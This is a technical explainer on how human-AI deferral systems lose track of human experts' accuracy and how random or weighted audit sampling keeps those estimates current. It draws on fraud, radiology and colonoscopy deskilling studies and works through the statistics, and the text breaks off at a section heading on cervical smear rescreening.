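# Audit sampling and forced exploration for keeping estimates of human accuracy current

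## Why a system that defers to people loses track of how accurate they are

Many organisations split a stream of decisions between an AI model and people. A payment company's model clears most purchases and passes the doubtful ones to fraud analysts. A content filter removes the obvious violations and leaves the rest to moderators. Researchers call handing a case to a person *deferral*, and the study of rules for doing it well *learning to defer*. For every case, such a rule needs estimates of how likely the model is to be right and how likely the person is to be right. The estimate for the person is harder to keep current, because people's accuracy changes and the system normally gets evidence of it only from the cases it sends them. Audit sampling and forced exploration supply the missing evidence by using some cases to measure how accurate people are now.

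### The deferral rule

The standard set-up comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. A classifier can answer any case. An expert can too, and may have information that the classifier lacks. A third component, the rejector, looks at the case and determines whose answer counts. Write m(x) for the chance that the model's best answer to case x is right, and a(x) for the chance that the person's answer is right. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the best rule is:

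defer case x if a(x) ≥ m(x); otherwise let the model decide.

Deferring a case has an expected error of 1 − a(x), keeping it has an expected error of 1 − m(x), and the rule chooses the smaller. Mozannar and Sontag also allow a penalty k for using the expert's time, measured in wrong answers. The person's chance of being right must then exceed the model's by at least k for the case to be deferred. Even a case that is difficult for the model can stay with it, for example when the model has a 60% chance of being right and the person has a 50% chance.

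The *deferral boundary* is the set of cases where a(x) and m(x) are nearly equal, so a small error in either estimate changes who decides. The confidently handled cases are far from this boundary, and the system leaves them to the model because the model is clearly more accurate than the person.

None of this allows for a person who gets tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, therefore give human accuracy a time index:

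defer case x at time t if aₜ(x) ≥ m(x).

Here t is a position in the person's sequence of work, such as the fortieth scan of a shift. The model's side has no t because Mou and colleagues assume that the task itself does not change. The same scan may now go to the radiologist at nine o'clock and to the model at noon, but only if the radiologist's accuracy falls below the model's in between. A radiologist who gets worse all day but stays more accurate than the model should keep the case, and tracking the decline would not change who reads it.

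### What the system gets to see

The rule takes aₜ(x) as given, but in practice someone has to estimate it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) uses online fraud detection as its running example. A model handles most purchases alone, and analysts see perhaps the hardest 5%. The company can score the analysts on that 5% if it later finds out which purchases were fraudulent, but on the other 95% there is no analyst's answer to score. Under this *selective feedback*, the system learns how a person performs only on the cases that person was given. Those cases are also far from a random sample, since they are the hardest ones for the model. Leitão and colleagues conclude that the standard learning-to-defer method cannot be updated with data from a running deferral system, because the cases the model kept lack a human answer and differ in kind from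 those it passed on.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) build this restriction into their mathematics. After each question, the system learns whether the model or expert that answered was right, but learns nothing about the others. This is called bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine he plays.

The *selective labels problem* is closely related. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) illustrate it with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court can find out whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing that defendant. The court lacks the truth about the case, whereas a system that defers lacks the person's answer, even though the truth may be known. Sometimes both are missing. As Leitão and colleagues point out, nobody learns whether a declined purchase was fraudulent, so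 even the cases that analysts decide may go unscored.

A system does not lose track of a model's accuracy in the same way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that an analyst can run an AI system on past cases to see what it would have recommended, but cannot rerun the loan officer who decided them. Running the model on any set of old cases with known answers therefore brings the estimate of its accuracy up to date. Showing the loan officer an old file takes up the officer's time and measures their accuracy now, not when they decided the case.

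### A trap that closes in one direction

Suppose someone who reads scans is right on 90% of a certain kind of case, and a model is right on 85%. The system estimates the person's accuracy from the last 50 such cases that person answered.

1. The reader has a bad week and gets 40 of 50 right. The estimate drops to 80%.
2. Since 80% is below 85%, the rule now leaves all these cases to the model.
3. The reader recovers and would again be right 90% of the time.
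4. No new answers arrive, so the same 50 answers remain the latest 50. The estimate stays at 80%, and the model keeps the cases.

With 1,000 such cases a week, the model makes about 150 errors where the reader would have made 100. That adds about 50 errors every week until someone intervenes. Nothing in the system's records looks wrong, because the reader did get 40 out of 50 cases right.

Now suppose the estimate is too high because the reader's accuracy has slipped to 80% while the estimate from the last 50 answers is still 90%. The system keeps deferring, and each new answer replaces an old one. The estimate falls by an average of a fifth of a percentage point per case, so after about 25 cases it reaches the model's 85%, and the system soon stops deferring. The overestimate causes one or two extra errors. The system can correct an estimate that is too high because it keeps deferring and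 seeing new answers, which it stops doing when the estimate is too low.

The same thing can happen without a bad week. A reader with a steady accuracy of 90% will get 42 or fewer out of 50 cases right (84% or less) about one time in eight. If the system recomputes the average after every case, a run like that will eventually occur by chance.

The reader may still be receiving harder cases, on which the model scores only 60%, so the system continues to collect the reader's answers to those. It might detect the recovery if it uses these answers to estimate the reader's accuracy on other cases, but it will not if it keeps a separate estimate for each kind of case.

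Organisational researchers knew about this pattern well before anyone applied it to AI. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named it the hot stove effect: learners who repeat what has worked become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. They found that slower learning reduces the bias but also keeps learners longer with options that really are poor. The scan example shows the same trade-off. If the system averages over 500 answers instead of 50, one bad week will hardly move the estimate, but a reader who has truly slipped to 80% keeps the cases for about 250 rounds instead of 25. Denrell showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias persists even when a poor estimate only shrinks the sample, so sending the reader fewer cases instead of none does not remove it either.

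Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved a general version. Their main condition, which they call Exploit, is that a selection rule which picks an option with a given record would also pick it with a better one, other things being equal. With two options, that is enough to ensure that the observed average of each is, in expectation, no higher than its true average. It is strictly lower whenever the amount of data collected depends on the results so far. In their smallest example, a rule tries each option once and gives the third trial to whichever did better, with ties going to option 1. If the true success rates are μ₁ and μ₂, the average for option 1 is off by

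−½ · μ₁ · (1 − μ₁) · μ₂.

If the reader is option 1, with 90% accuracy, and the model is option 2, with 85%, the reader's estimated accuracy is on average 3.8 percentage points too low after only three trials. Both true accuracies stay fixed in this example, so the bias comes entirely from how the rule collects data. It collects more data on options with lucky records, which brings those estimates back towards the truth, but leaves unlucky records uncorrected.

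The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It applies only when the option and the time are both fixed in advance, as *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) points out. Stopping the count when the results look good, or reporting whichever option has the best record, pushes the bias upwards. So a manager who quotes the accuracy of this month's best reader may well be overstating it, even though the deferral rule lowers each reader's average.

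*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles by assuming that experts are always right and that a language model's accuracy is unknown. The system learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the case. The danger is that the system overestimates the model's accuracy, accepts its answers, and so skips the reviews that would have exposed the mistake. In both versions, an estimation error lasts when it stops the system from deferring to people.

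### How much human accuracy moves

There is decent evidence that people's accuracy changes over time, though the evidence varies in quality and the changes are often small. If accuracy never changed, one large test at the start would be enough to measure it.

*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) examined 197 time-stamped assessments from a workshop where radiologists read mammography test sets. A third of the cases had cancer. Specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that a reader correctly calls normal, was 82.74% between eight and ten in the morning, 71.70% between ten and noon, 81.39% in mid-afternoon and 73.95% after four o'clock. The share of cancers found did not vary significantly. There were as many radiologists as assessments, so the comparison appears to be between different people reading at different hours, not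 one person followed through a day. The analysis adjusted for experience and fellowship training, but other differences between early and late readers could remain.

Figures from clinical practice are smaller. *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (Radiology, 2020) studied radiology fellows reading abdominal and pelvic scans. According to AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, the study covered 10,090 scans and 32 fellows, and the rate of errors that affected later care was 2% by day and 3% by night. The rate ranged from 1.1% in the first half of the day shift to 3.7% after midnight. *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs* found no significant difference between morning, evening and night shifts in 1,006 X-ray examinations, but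 a sample of that size could easily miss a difference of one or two percentage points.

The cleanest data on how the same person's accuracy changes over time come from a much simpler task. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, paid 2,571 online workers to sort small photographs into ten categories such as cat, ship and truck. Each worker labelled 200 images in about 15 minutes, with an obvious picture every 20 trials as an attention check. The researchers built the dataset, called CIFAR-10H, to record how human answers spread across the categories. Mou and colleagues later used the raw answers to compare each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for eighteen workers, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. One of the nine fell to about 15% accuracy around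 the hundredth image and then returned to the earlier level, which is the pattern that triggers the trap.

Sudden collapses in accuracy are rare in a quarter of an hour of easy work, affecting nine of 2,571 workers, or about one in 290. Luck explains few of them, since a worker with a constant accuracy of 95% would show such a fall only about once in 2,000 sessions. Harder images do not explain them either, because other workers stayed accurate on the same images.

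It is less clear whether drift of a realistic size would often change who should decide. For their chest X-ray experiment, Mou and colleagues based the pattern of drift over a radiologist's working week on a study of 117,402 preliminary reports by residents. Agreement with the final, senior-reviewed report generally fell over the day and partly recovered around midday. Because agreement is not the same as accuracy, they rescaled the curve to the accuracy range of real radiologists. The resulting drift was too small to change the deferral decision over the week, so they had to amplify it to get a useful test. A stale estimate may therefore do no harm for a long time if the people and the model in a system are far apart in accuracy.

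Whether a system defers to a person can change how accurate that person is. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) assume in their simulations that only the cases sent to a person add to fatigue. If that is right, a tired reader recovers once the system stops deferring to them. Over months, accuracy may fall instead, as in a study of colonoscopists whose unaided detection rate fell after AI assistance became routine. The system's estimate misses both changes because it is still based on the answers the person gave before deferral stopped.

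### Audits and what they cost

The direct remedy is to give people some cases that the system would otherwise decide itself. An *audit* is a case given to a person to measure that person's accuracy. In a *binding audit*, the person's answer becomes the decision. In *parallel reading*, the person also answers, but the system's decision stands. Either kind needs a *reference answer*, such as a biopsy result or a panel's verdict, to score the person against. Without one, the audit measures only how often the person and the model agree.

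*Forced exploration*, an idea from bandit theory, means choosing an option that currently looks worse, at a set rate, to learn about it. A binding audit is an instance of it. In the scan example, the system might send the reader one case in twenty despite the 80% estimate. With 1,000 cases a week, that yields 50 fresh answers a week, enough to replace the whole stale record.

A system can also correct an expert's answer before using it, which is a middle ground between letting the answer decide and only recording it. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) study systems that learn such a correction in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*. With a correction, an inaccurate expert may still be worth asking. But the same problem reappears, because early errors, made while the correction is still crude, can lead the system to skip queries that would have been useful later.

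How much auditing is worth doing depends on its costs, and it is easy to count only one of them. Saketos and colleagues write the cost of each round as a sum:

cost = c_hold × (cases waiting) + c_exp × (1 if the system defers) + c_e × (1 if it accepts a wrong model answer).

The terms stand for delay, labour and wrong decisions. Experts never err in their model, so deferring can never make a decision worse. With fallible people, a binding audit can make a decision worse because the reader's answer replaces the model's, while a parallel reading leaves the decision unchanged. Suppose the model is right on 97% of some group of cases and the reader on 90%. A hundred binding audits there produce about seven extra wrong decisions, while a hundred parallel readings produce none for the same labour. At the deferral boundary the difference nearly vanishes, and a binding audit may even improve the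 decision. When the reader in the trap is back at 90% against the model's 85%, a binding audit improves the decision on average.

An audited scan delays other people's cases because it takes a place in the reader's queue and everything behind it waits. Saketos and colleagues give a formula for this delay when the experts finish one case per round with probability μ. Clearing a queue of b cases incurs a total waiting penalty of c_hold × b(b + 1) / 2μ, where c_hold is the penalty for each round a case waits. Adding one more case to a queue of b increases the total by c_hold × (b + 1) / μ, so an audit that arrives when nine cases are already waiting adds ten times as large a penalty as one that arrives when the reader is idle. Parallel reading delays other cases just as much because it occupies the reader just as long, but the audited case itself need not wait for the reader's answer.

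## Sending a random fraction of cases to people

The simplest way to choose cases for audit is by lottery. When the deferral rule would leave a case to the model, the system draws a random number and, with a small fixed probability r, sends the case to a person anyway. Cases that the rule defers go to a person as usual. If π(x) is the chance that case x reaches a person, then

π(x) = 1 if the rule defers x, and π(x) = r if the rule leaves x to the model.

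Here r is the audit rate. At 2%, a scan that the model would almost certainly read correctly still has a one-in-fifty chance of reaching a radiologist. Statisticians use the term *positivity* for the requirement that every case has a nonzero chance of being selected. The system sets this chance, so it is known, and each audited case stands for 50 that the model would otherwise have handled. If the chances differ between cases, an analyst can correct for that by weighting.

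Because the random selection does not depend on the person's record, an average over the audited cases alone does not have the downward bias that Nie and colleagues proved. On average, it equals the person's true accuracy on the cases the model keeps.

Positivity has to hold for every period and every person whose accuracy the system estimates. For example, if scans taken at night only go to the night readers, no number of audits will show how accurately the day readers would read them.

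### Why a fixed rule cannot do this

Under an ordinary deferral rule, π(x) is either 1 or 0. Running the system for longer produces more human answers on cases where π(x) is 1, but none on cases where π(x) is 0.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) works out the consequences for lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. The simulated bank wants to lend to anyone with at least a 70% chance of repaying. It begins by lending only above some credit score, fits a model to the repayments, and then lends wherever the model predicts more than 70%. The simulation used 10,000 applicants for each starting score, with scores ranging from 500 to 800. Starting at 650 or higher led to essentially useless lending rules, and a larger sample did not help. A lower starting score could lead to a rule close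 to the best one, but the bank still learned nothing about the people it turned away.

Updating the rule repeatedly may not help either. Suppose the bank starts out too strict, and call an update exploring if it accepts anyone whom the previous rule would have rejected. The bank needs at least one exploring update to reach the best rule. If update t is exploring with probability at most δₜ, the chance that the bank has reached the best rule is at most the sum of the δₜ so far. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that many common learning algorithms change their decisions only when they make errors on the training data. With such an algorithm, a bank whose few borrowers all repay sees no errors, so every δₜ is zero and the bank never reaches the best rule.

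The argument also applies to deferral, where giving a case to a person corresponds to granting a loan, a correct answer to repayment, and the model's accuracy to the 70% threshold. If a system gives readers too few cases, they may answer all of them correctly without the system ever collecting evidence that they could take more.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of case a nonzero chance of being picked. They do not recommend deciding every case at random, which would mean releasing defendants at random in bail cases. A bank can lend to everyone it expects to repay and to a random selection of the others, as in the audit lottery. They prove that such policies can get arbitrarily close to the best rule's profit as the chance given to the others shrinks. However, estimates become very noisy for the cases that the policy rarely picks.

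Kilbertus and colleagues note that accepting every n-th case, instead of a random sample, would also satisfy the condition. Auditing every fiftieth case fixes the number of audits exactly, but those cases may line up with a pattern in the queue, such as one scanner's batches, and readers may learn to predict them. Random selection avoids both problems.

In the lending example, the bank could explore for a while and then stop because the link between applicants and repayment never changes. People's accuracy changes, so a system that tracks it has to keep sending them a random fraction of cases.

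### How many audits it takes

Suppose the model confidently handles 10,000 cases a week and the audit rate is 2%, which gives about 200 audits a week. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between measured and true accuracy, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of audits. With an accuracy of 90% and 200 audits it is 2.1 percentage points. A measured accuracy of 90% is thus compatible with a true one of anywhere from about 86% to 94%.

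This is precise enough to track a team's accuracy but not each member's. If ten readers share the audits, each gets 20 a week, and the standard error for each is 6.7 points. A reader with a steady accuracy of 90% will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about one week in seven or eight. Among ten such readers, at least one will score that badly in about three weeks out of four, so a manager who checks individual scores every week will usually find someone who seems to have dropped to 80% or lower, even if nobody has changed.

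The precision of an accuracy estimate depends on the number of audits, not their share of all cases. To get 200 audits a week, a company with 100,000 confidently handled cases needs to audit 0.2% of them, while a clinic with 500 needs to audit 40%. Accuracy on rare conditions is even harder to estimate. If one scan in a hundred shows a cancer, 200 random audits will include about two cancers, far too few to estimate how often readers miss them.

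Often the question is whether accuracy has fallen below some earlier level. To detect a fall from 90% to 85%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall, the number of audits needed is

n = [1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)]² / 0.05² ≈ 252.

The factor 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% chance. At 200 audits a week, the team has enough after about nine days, but a single reader with 20 a week needs nearly 13 weeks. A fall half as large, to 87.5%, takes about 950 audits to detect. These figures assume that the earlier 90% is known exactly. If it comes from a sample of the same size as the later one, detecting the fall to 85% takes about 540 audits in each sample. A manager who runs the test on a fresh sample every week can expect two or three false alarms a year from a team whose accuracy never changes.

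Pooling several weeks of audits makes the estimate steadier. Four weeks provide 800 audits, which lowers the standard error to 1.1 points, but the average audit in the pool is then two weeks old. If accuracy drops overnight from 90% to 85%, the pooled estimate will on average be 88.75% after one week and 87.5% after two, and will reach 85% only after four.

How long the window should be depends on how fast accuracy changes. If it declines steadily by d each week, an average over the last W weeks is about dW/2 too high. With n audits a week, the typical total error is

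√( p(1 − p)/(nW) + (dW/2)² ),

which is smallest when W is the cube root of 2p(1 − p)/(nd²). For a team with 200 audits a week that loses one percentage point a week, the best window is about two weeks, with a typical error of 1.8 points. Windows of one week and four weeks both give more than 2 points. If the decline is only a tenth of a point a week, the best window is nearly ten weeks. For one reader with 20 audits a week who is losing a point a week, it is four and a half weeks, and the error is still 3.9 points. Since nobody knows d in advance, choosing a window amounts to guessing how fast people change.

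### AI-free days in four Polish clinics

Four endoscopy clinics in Poland did something close to random auditing, but at a far higher rate and for a different purpose. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the clinics' records to find out how doctors perform without AI after getting used to it. The AI tool marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination but leaves all decisions to the doctor, so this is not a deferral system. The difficulty is similar, though, because if the tool is always on, nobody sees how well the doctor does alone.

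The clinics were taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial that assigned examinations to AI or no AI by date. On AI days the processor switched on automatically. Each clinic introduced the tool in late 2021, and the study compared AI-free examinations from the three months before with those from the three months after. It left out each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. Of the remaining 1,382 examinations after the introduction, 648 (47%) were AI-free.

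The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

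With AI, the detection rate in the later period was 25.3% (186 of 734). If the clinics had left the tool on every day, their latest figure for unaided work would have remained 28.4%, and the tool would have appeared to make detection worse. Compared with the current unaided figure of 22.4%, the tool appears to improve detection, though the difference of 2.9 points could be due to chance (a simple 95% interval runs from about −1.6 to 7.4).

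An audit rate of 2% would have been too low to detect the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. It would have produced about 28 AI-free examinations, with a standard error of nearly 8 points. Detecting a fall of that size with the test described above takes about 330 AI-free examinations, or nearly a quarter of all the examinations in the later period.

### Did AI cause the fall?

Assignment by date makes the AI and AI-free examinations within the later period comparable, but it doesn't make the later period comparable with the earlier one, because patients were not randomly assigned to come in October or February. The before-and-after comparison is therefore observational, and other changes that winter could explain the result.

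The clinics' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that doctors might have found less just because they were busier or more tired. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

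The patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age, sex and alarm symptoms barely changed the estimated effect. But the clinics' data lacked a reason for 37% of the examinations, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some differences between the patient groups probably remain. Zhou also notes that the study does not make clear whether all the later AI-free patients were randomly assigned, and that it lacks withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 critical review, adds the season and longer-term trends to the possible explanations.

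The fall was also very uneven. It was largest, at 12.1 points, at the clinic that had started with the highest detection rate, 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because an unusually high first figure is partly luck and the next one tends to be lower. About two thirds of the overall fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. With so few doctors, that difference is hard to interpret. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that the study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive answers.

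The cause of the decline matters less for deciding who should handle a case. If doctors working alone really are finding less this month, a system should use the lower figure, whether the cause is AI, workload or habit. But this requires evidence that the doctors have changed and not the patients. A detection rate can't provide it, because the rate depends on how many patients have the condition as well as on the doctors' accuracy.

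Suppose 45% of patients have an adenoma and doctors find one in 63% of those patients. The detection rate is then about 28.4%. It would fall to 22.4% if doctors found adenomas in only about half of the patients who have them, or if doctors were as good as before but only 35.5% of patients had an adenoma. Telling these apart requires knowing which patients had adenomas that the doctor missed, and routine colonoscopy does not provide that information. In audit terms, a pathologist can provide a reference answer for what the doctor removes, but there is none for what the doctor overlooks.

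A detection rate also counts a tiny adenoma the same as a dangerous one. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost identical in the two periods, at 0.062 and 0.063, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique finds it somewhat reassuring for patients that cancer detection did not fall. But with only 14 cancers in total, the study could hardly have shown a fall.

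### Later studies

Nobody has yet reproduced the Polish result, though the two larger studies that looked for a similar loss differed from it in important ways.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it, so the doctors kept working both ways, as in Poland. The analysis covered 2,356 matched patients in each group. It used a cumulative sum, a running total of how far each result is above or below expectation, in which a small but lasting change appears as a steady slope. Detection without AI did not decline. It improved among doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% and did not change significantly among the others. However, doctors may improve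 over three years for reasons unrelated to AI, which could hide a loss.

The Japanese data also show that a detection rate may reveal little about serious disease. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) pointed out that doctors found significantly more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that the tool might distract them with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team put the numbers at 31 without AI and 16 with it, but thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier explanation, because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across and a doctor would hardly need AI to see them.

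In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) studied 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 doctors in Norway performed in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share was 31.9% before and 36.3% after, but the difference almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. The doctors who had found the most polyps at the start did most of the examinations in the last phase.

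For the experienced doctors, a simple 95% interval around the change runs from a fall of about 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. A fall as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely, but the interval doesn't rule out a fall of three or four points. The trial also had less power than planned. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that 688 examinations per phase in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a change from 30% to 35%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 1,380, and with 688 the chance is only about 50%. The experienced group had more than 1,000 examinations in every phase, but the less experienced group had only 476 in the last one, and three of its doctors contributed 25 or fewer each.

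The two studies also differed in timing. The Norwegian trial measured doctors after AI had been removed, whereas the Polish study measured them on AI-free days while they were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is removed. If so, both results could be right, and the Polish one would be more relevant to deferral, where people work alone on some cases while the AI handles others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), a letter about the Polish study, recommends that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators and schedule periods of work with the AI switched off.

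## Choosing which cases to audit without biasing the estimate

Most random audits check cases where there is little to learn. If a reader is right on 98% of easy scans, 49 of every 50 audits of those scans will find that the reader was right, as expected. A system can audit difficult cases more often, but a plain average over the audited cases is then misleading because they no longer resemble the whole stream. The standard remedy in survey statistics is to record each case's probability of selection and weight its result by the inverse of that probability.

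### The weighted estimate

Write πᵢ for the chance that the system audits case i. Let eᵢ be 1 if the person would get the case wrong and 0 otherwise. For a stream of N cases, the estimated accuracy is

Â = 1 − (1/N) × Σ eᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the audited cases.

An error on a case with a 2% chance of selection counts as 50 errors, and one on a case with a 20% chance counts as five. The sum over audited cases equals the sum of Sᵢeᵢ/πᵢ over all N cases, where Sᵢ is 1 if the system audits case i and 0 if it does not. On average, Sᵢ equals πᵢ, so each term equals eᵢ and the sum equals the true number of errors, which makes the estimate unbiased.

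This works for any probabilities above zero. The system may change them in response to earlier results, as long as it sets each one before seeing the answer. The weighted estimate therefore avoids the downward bias that Nie and colleagues proved for plain averages.

Badly chosen probabilities do cost precision. If the system draws separately for each case, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) × Σ eᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ, summed over all cases,

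and tiny probabilities make it very large. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 weekly cases each have a 0.1% chance of selection, and that the reader would get 100 of them wrong. Those errors lower the true accuracy by one percentage point. In about nine weeks out of ten the audits find none of them. In the remaining week they usually find one, which counts as 1,000 errors and takes ten points off the estimate. The average over many weeks is right, but no single week's figure is any use. Raising the chance to 2% costs about 19 more audits a week and cuts the standard error from this group from 3.2 points to 0.7.

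The formula counts errors because they are rarer than correct answers. With a 2% audit rate and 90% accuracy, the estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points. Weighting the correct answers instead would also be unbiased, but the standard error would be 6.6 points because the estimate would vary with the number of cases the lottery picked.

A prediction can reduce the noise further. The system predicts an error rate for every case, adds up the predictions, and uses the audits only to correct them:

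Â = 1 − (1/N) × [Σ êᵢ over all cases + Σ (eᵢ − êᵢ)/πᵢ over the audited cases].

Here êᵢ is the predicted error rate, again fixed before the audit. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it.

### Dividing 200 audits

Suppose 90% of the stream is easy for people, who get 98% of it right, and 10% is hard, with 80% right. Overall accuracy is then 96.2%. If W is a group's share of the stream, p the accuracy in it and n its number of audits, the standard error of the overall estimate is

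√( Σ W² p(1 − p)/n ), summed over the groups.

Dividing 200 audits in proportion to the stream gives 180 easy cases and 20 hard ones, with a standard error of 1.30 points. The standard error is lowest when the number of audits in each group, n, is proportional to W × √(p(1 − p)), the group's share of the stream times its standard deviation. This product is 0.126 for the easy cases and 0.040 for the hard ones, so they get about 152 and 48 audits, and the standard error falls to 1.17 points. Proportional allocation would need about 244 audits to reach the same standard error.

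The gain is modest, and it is easy to shift too many audits to the hard cases. Auditing 100 easy and 100 hard cases gives 1.32 points, slightly worse than proportional allocation, and auditing 20 easy and 180 hard cases gives 2.8. The easy cases still need most of the audits because they make up most of the stream.

Weighting the results matters more than the exact split of audits between easy and hard cases. In a typical week, auditors might find 3 errors in 152 easy cases and 10 in 48 hard ones. The unweighted accuracy is 187 out of 200, or 93.5%. In a week of 10,000 cases, each audited easy case represents about 59 cases and each hard one about 21, so the weighted estimate is 96.1%.

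A different allocation is better if the aim is to place the deferral boundary. Suppose the model is right on 99.9% of the easy cases and 85% of the hard ones. Giving the easy cases to the reader could raise accuracy on them by at most 0.1 percentage points. On the hard cases, the reader's true accuracy is 80%, close enough to the model's 85% that a lucky sample can make the reader look better. If the system relies on the audits alone, it wrongly gives the hard cases to the reader 41% of the time with 20 audits of hard cases, 23% with 48, and 4% with all 200. Most audits therefore belong near the boundary, with a few elsewhere in case the boundary has moved. This design gives a poor estimate of overall accuracy, so designers have to decide what they want to estimate before they set the audit probabilities.

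*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) uses selective querying in this way to train a deferral system. Its algorithm queries at most one expert per case and sets each expert's probability of being queried partly from how the remaining candidate deferral rules score that expert. It used significantly fewer queries in experiments, but it is designed to learn who should decide, not to report anyone's accuracy.

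### Audits of human labels

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested targeted audits on four collections of labels whose corrected versions were already available. One of them, CIFAR-10N, consists of 50,000 small photographs labelled by people, so its share of wrong labels is a human error rate. The method sorts records into groups and divides 70% of audits among them in proportion to each group's share of the records times its estimated standard deviation. It divides the other 30% in proportion to group size alone. This guarantees every record a reasonable chance of selection, so no audit can count for more than about 3.3 times what it would under purely random selection. The method also uses predictions, which it updates after each audit.

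Sampling by group took a median of 790 audits on CIFAR-10N to measure the error rate to within two points at 95.5% confidence, compared with 980 when picking records at random. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it took 603 audits instead of 814. It saved only 9% and 4% on the other two collections. Lin and colleagues note that the method helps little when the groups are similar.

An older method, which picks records in proportion to their predicted chance of being wrong, needed more than 5,000 audits on both CIFAR-10N and the Kenyan records. It rarely checks records that seem likely to be correct, so an unexpected error among them gets a very large weight. Some of the gap comes from how the older method calculates its intervals, since a version that picks records at random still needed 2,016 audits on the Kenyan data.

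Predictions seem to have helped more than the choice of cases on these two collections. On the Kenyan records, the textbook formula for a random sample required 1,481 audits. Using predictions with random selection reduced that to 814, and targeting reduced it further to 603. But on the other two collections, the textbook formula needed the fewest audits of the three. That formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance, whereas the new intervals stay valid however often the auditor looks at them, so a manager could check them every week without accumulating false alarms.

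All these audits estimate the error rate of a fixed collection, and Lin and colleagues leave error patterns that change over time to future work. A system could treat each week's cases as a new collection. If a reader's error pattern had changed since last week, the old predictions would be less useful, but the weighted estimate would still be unbiased.

Reference answers can be expensive too, so a system may pay for them in only some of its audits. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) simulates this with two human coders and an adjudicator. It recommends auditing 10–20% of cases and sending 10–25% of those to the adjudicator, mostly where the coders disagree. Each adjudicated case must then be weighted by the inverse of its combined chance of being audited and adjudicated. For example, a case with a 2% chance of audit and, once audited, a 10% chance of adjudication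 gets a weight of 500. Guaranteeing cases where the coders agree at least a 5% chance of adjudication made little difference in these simulations, which estimated a coefficient in a statistical model. That minimum may matter more for estimating the coders' accuracy, which depends more directly on how often both are wrong together.

### Rescreening cervical smears

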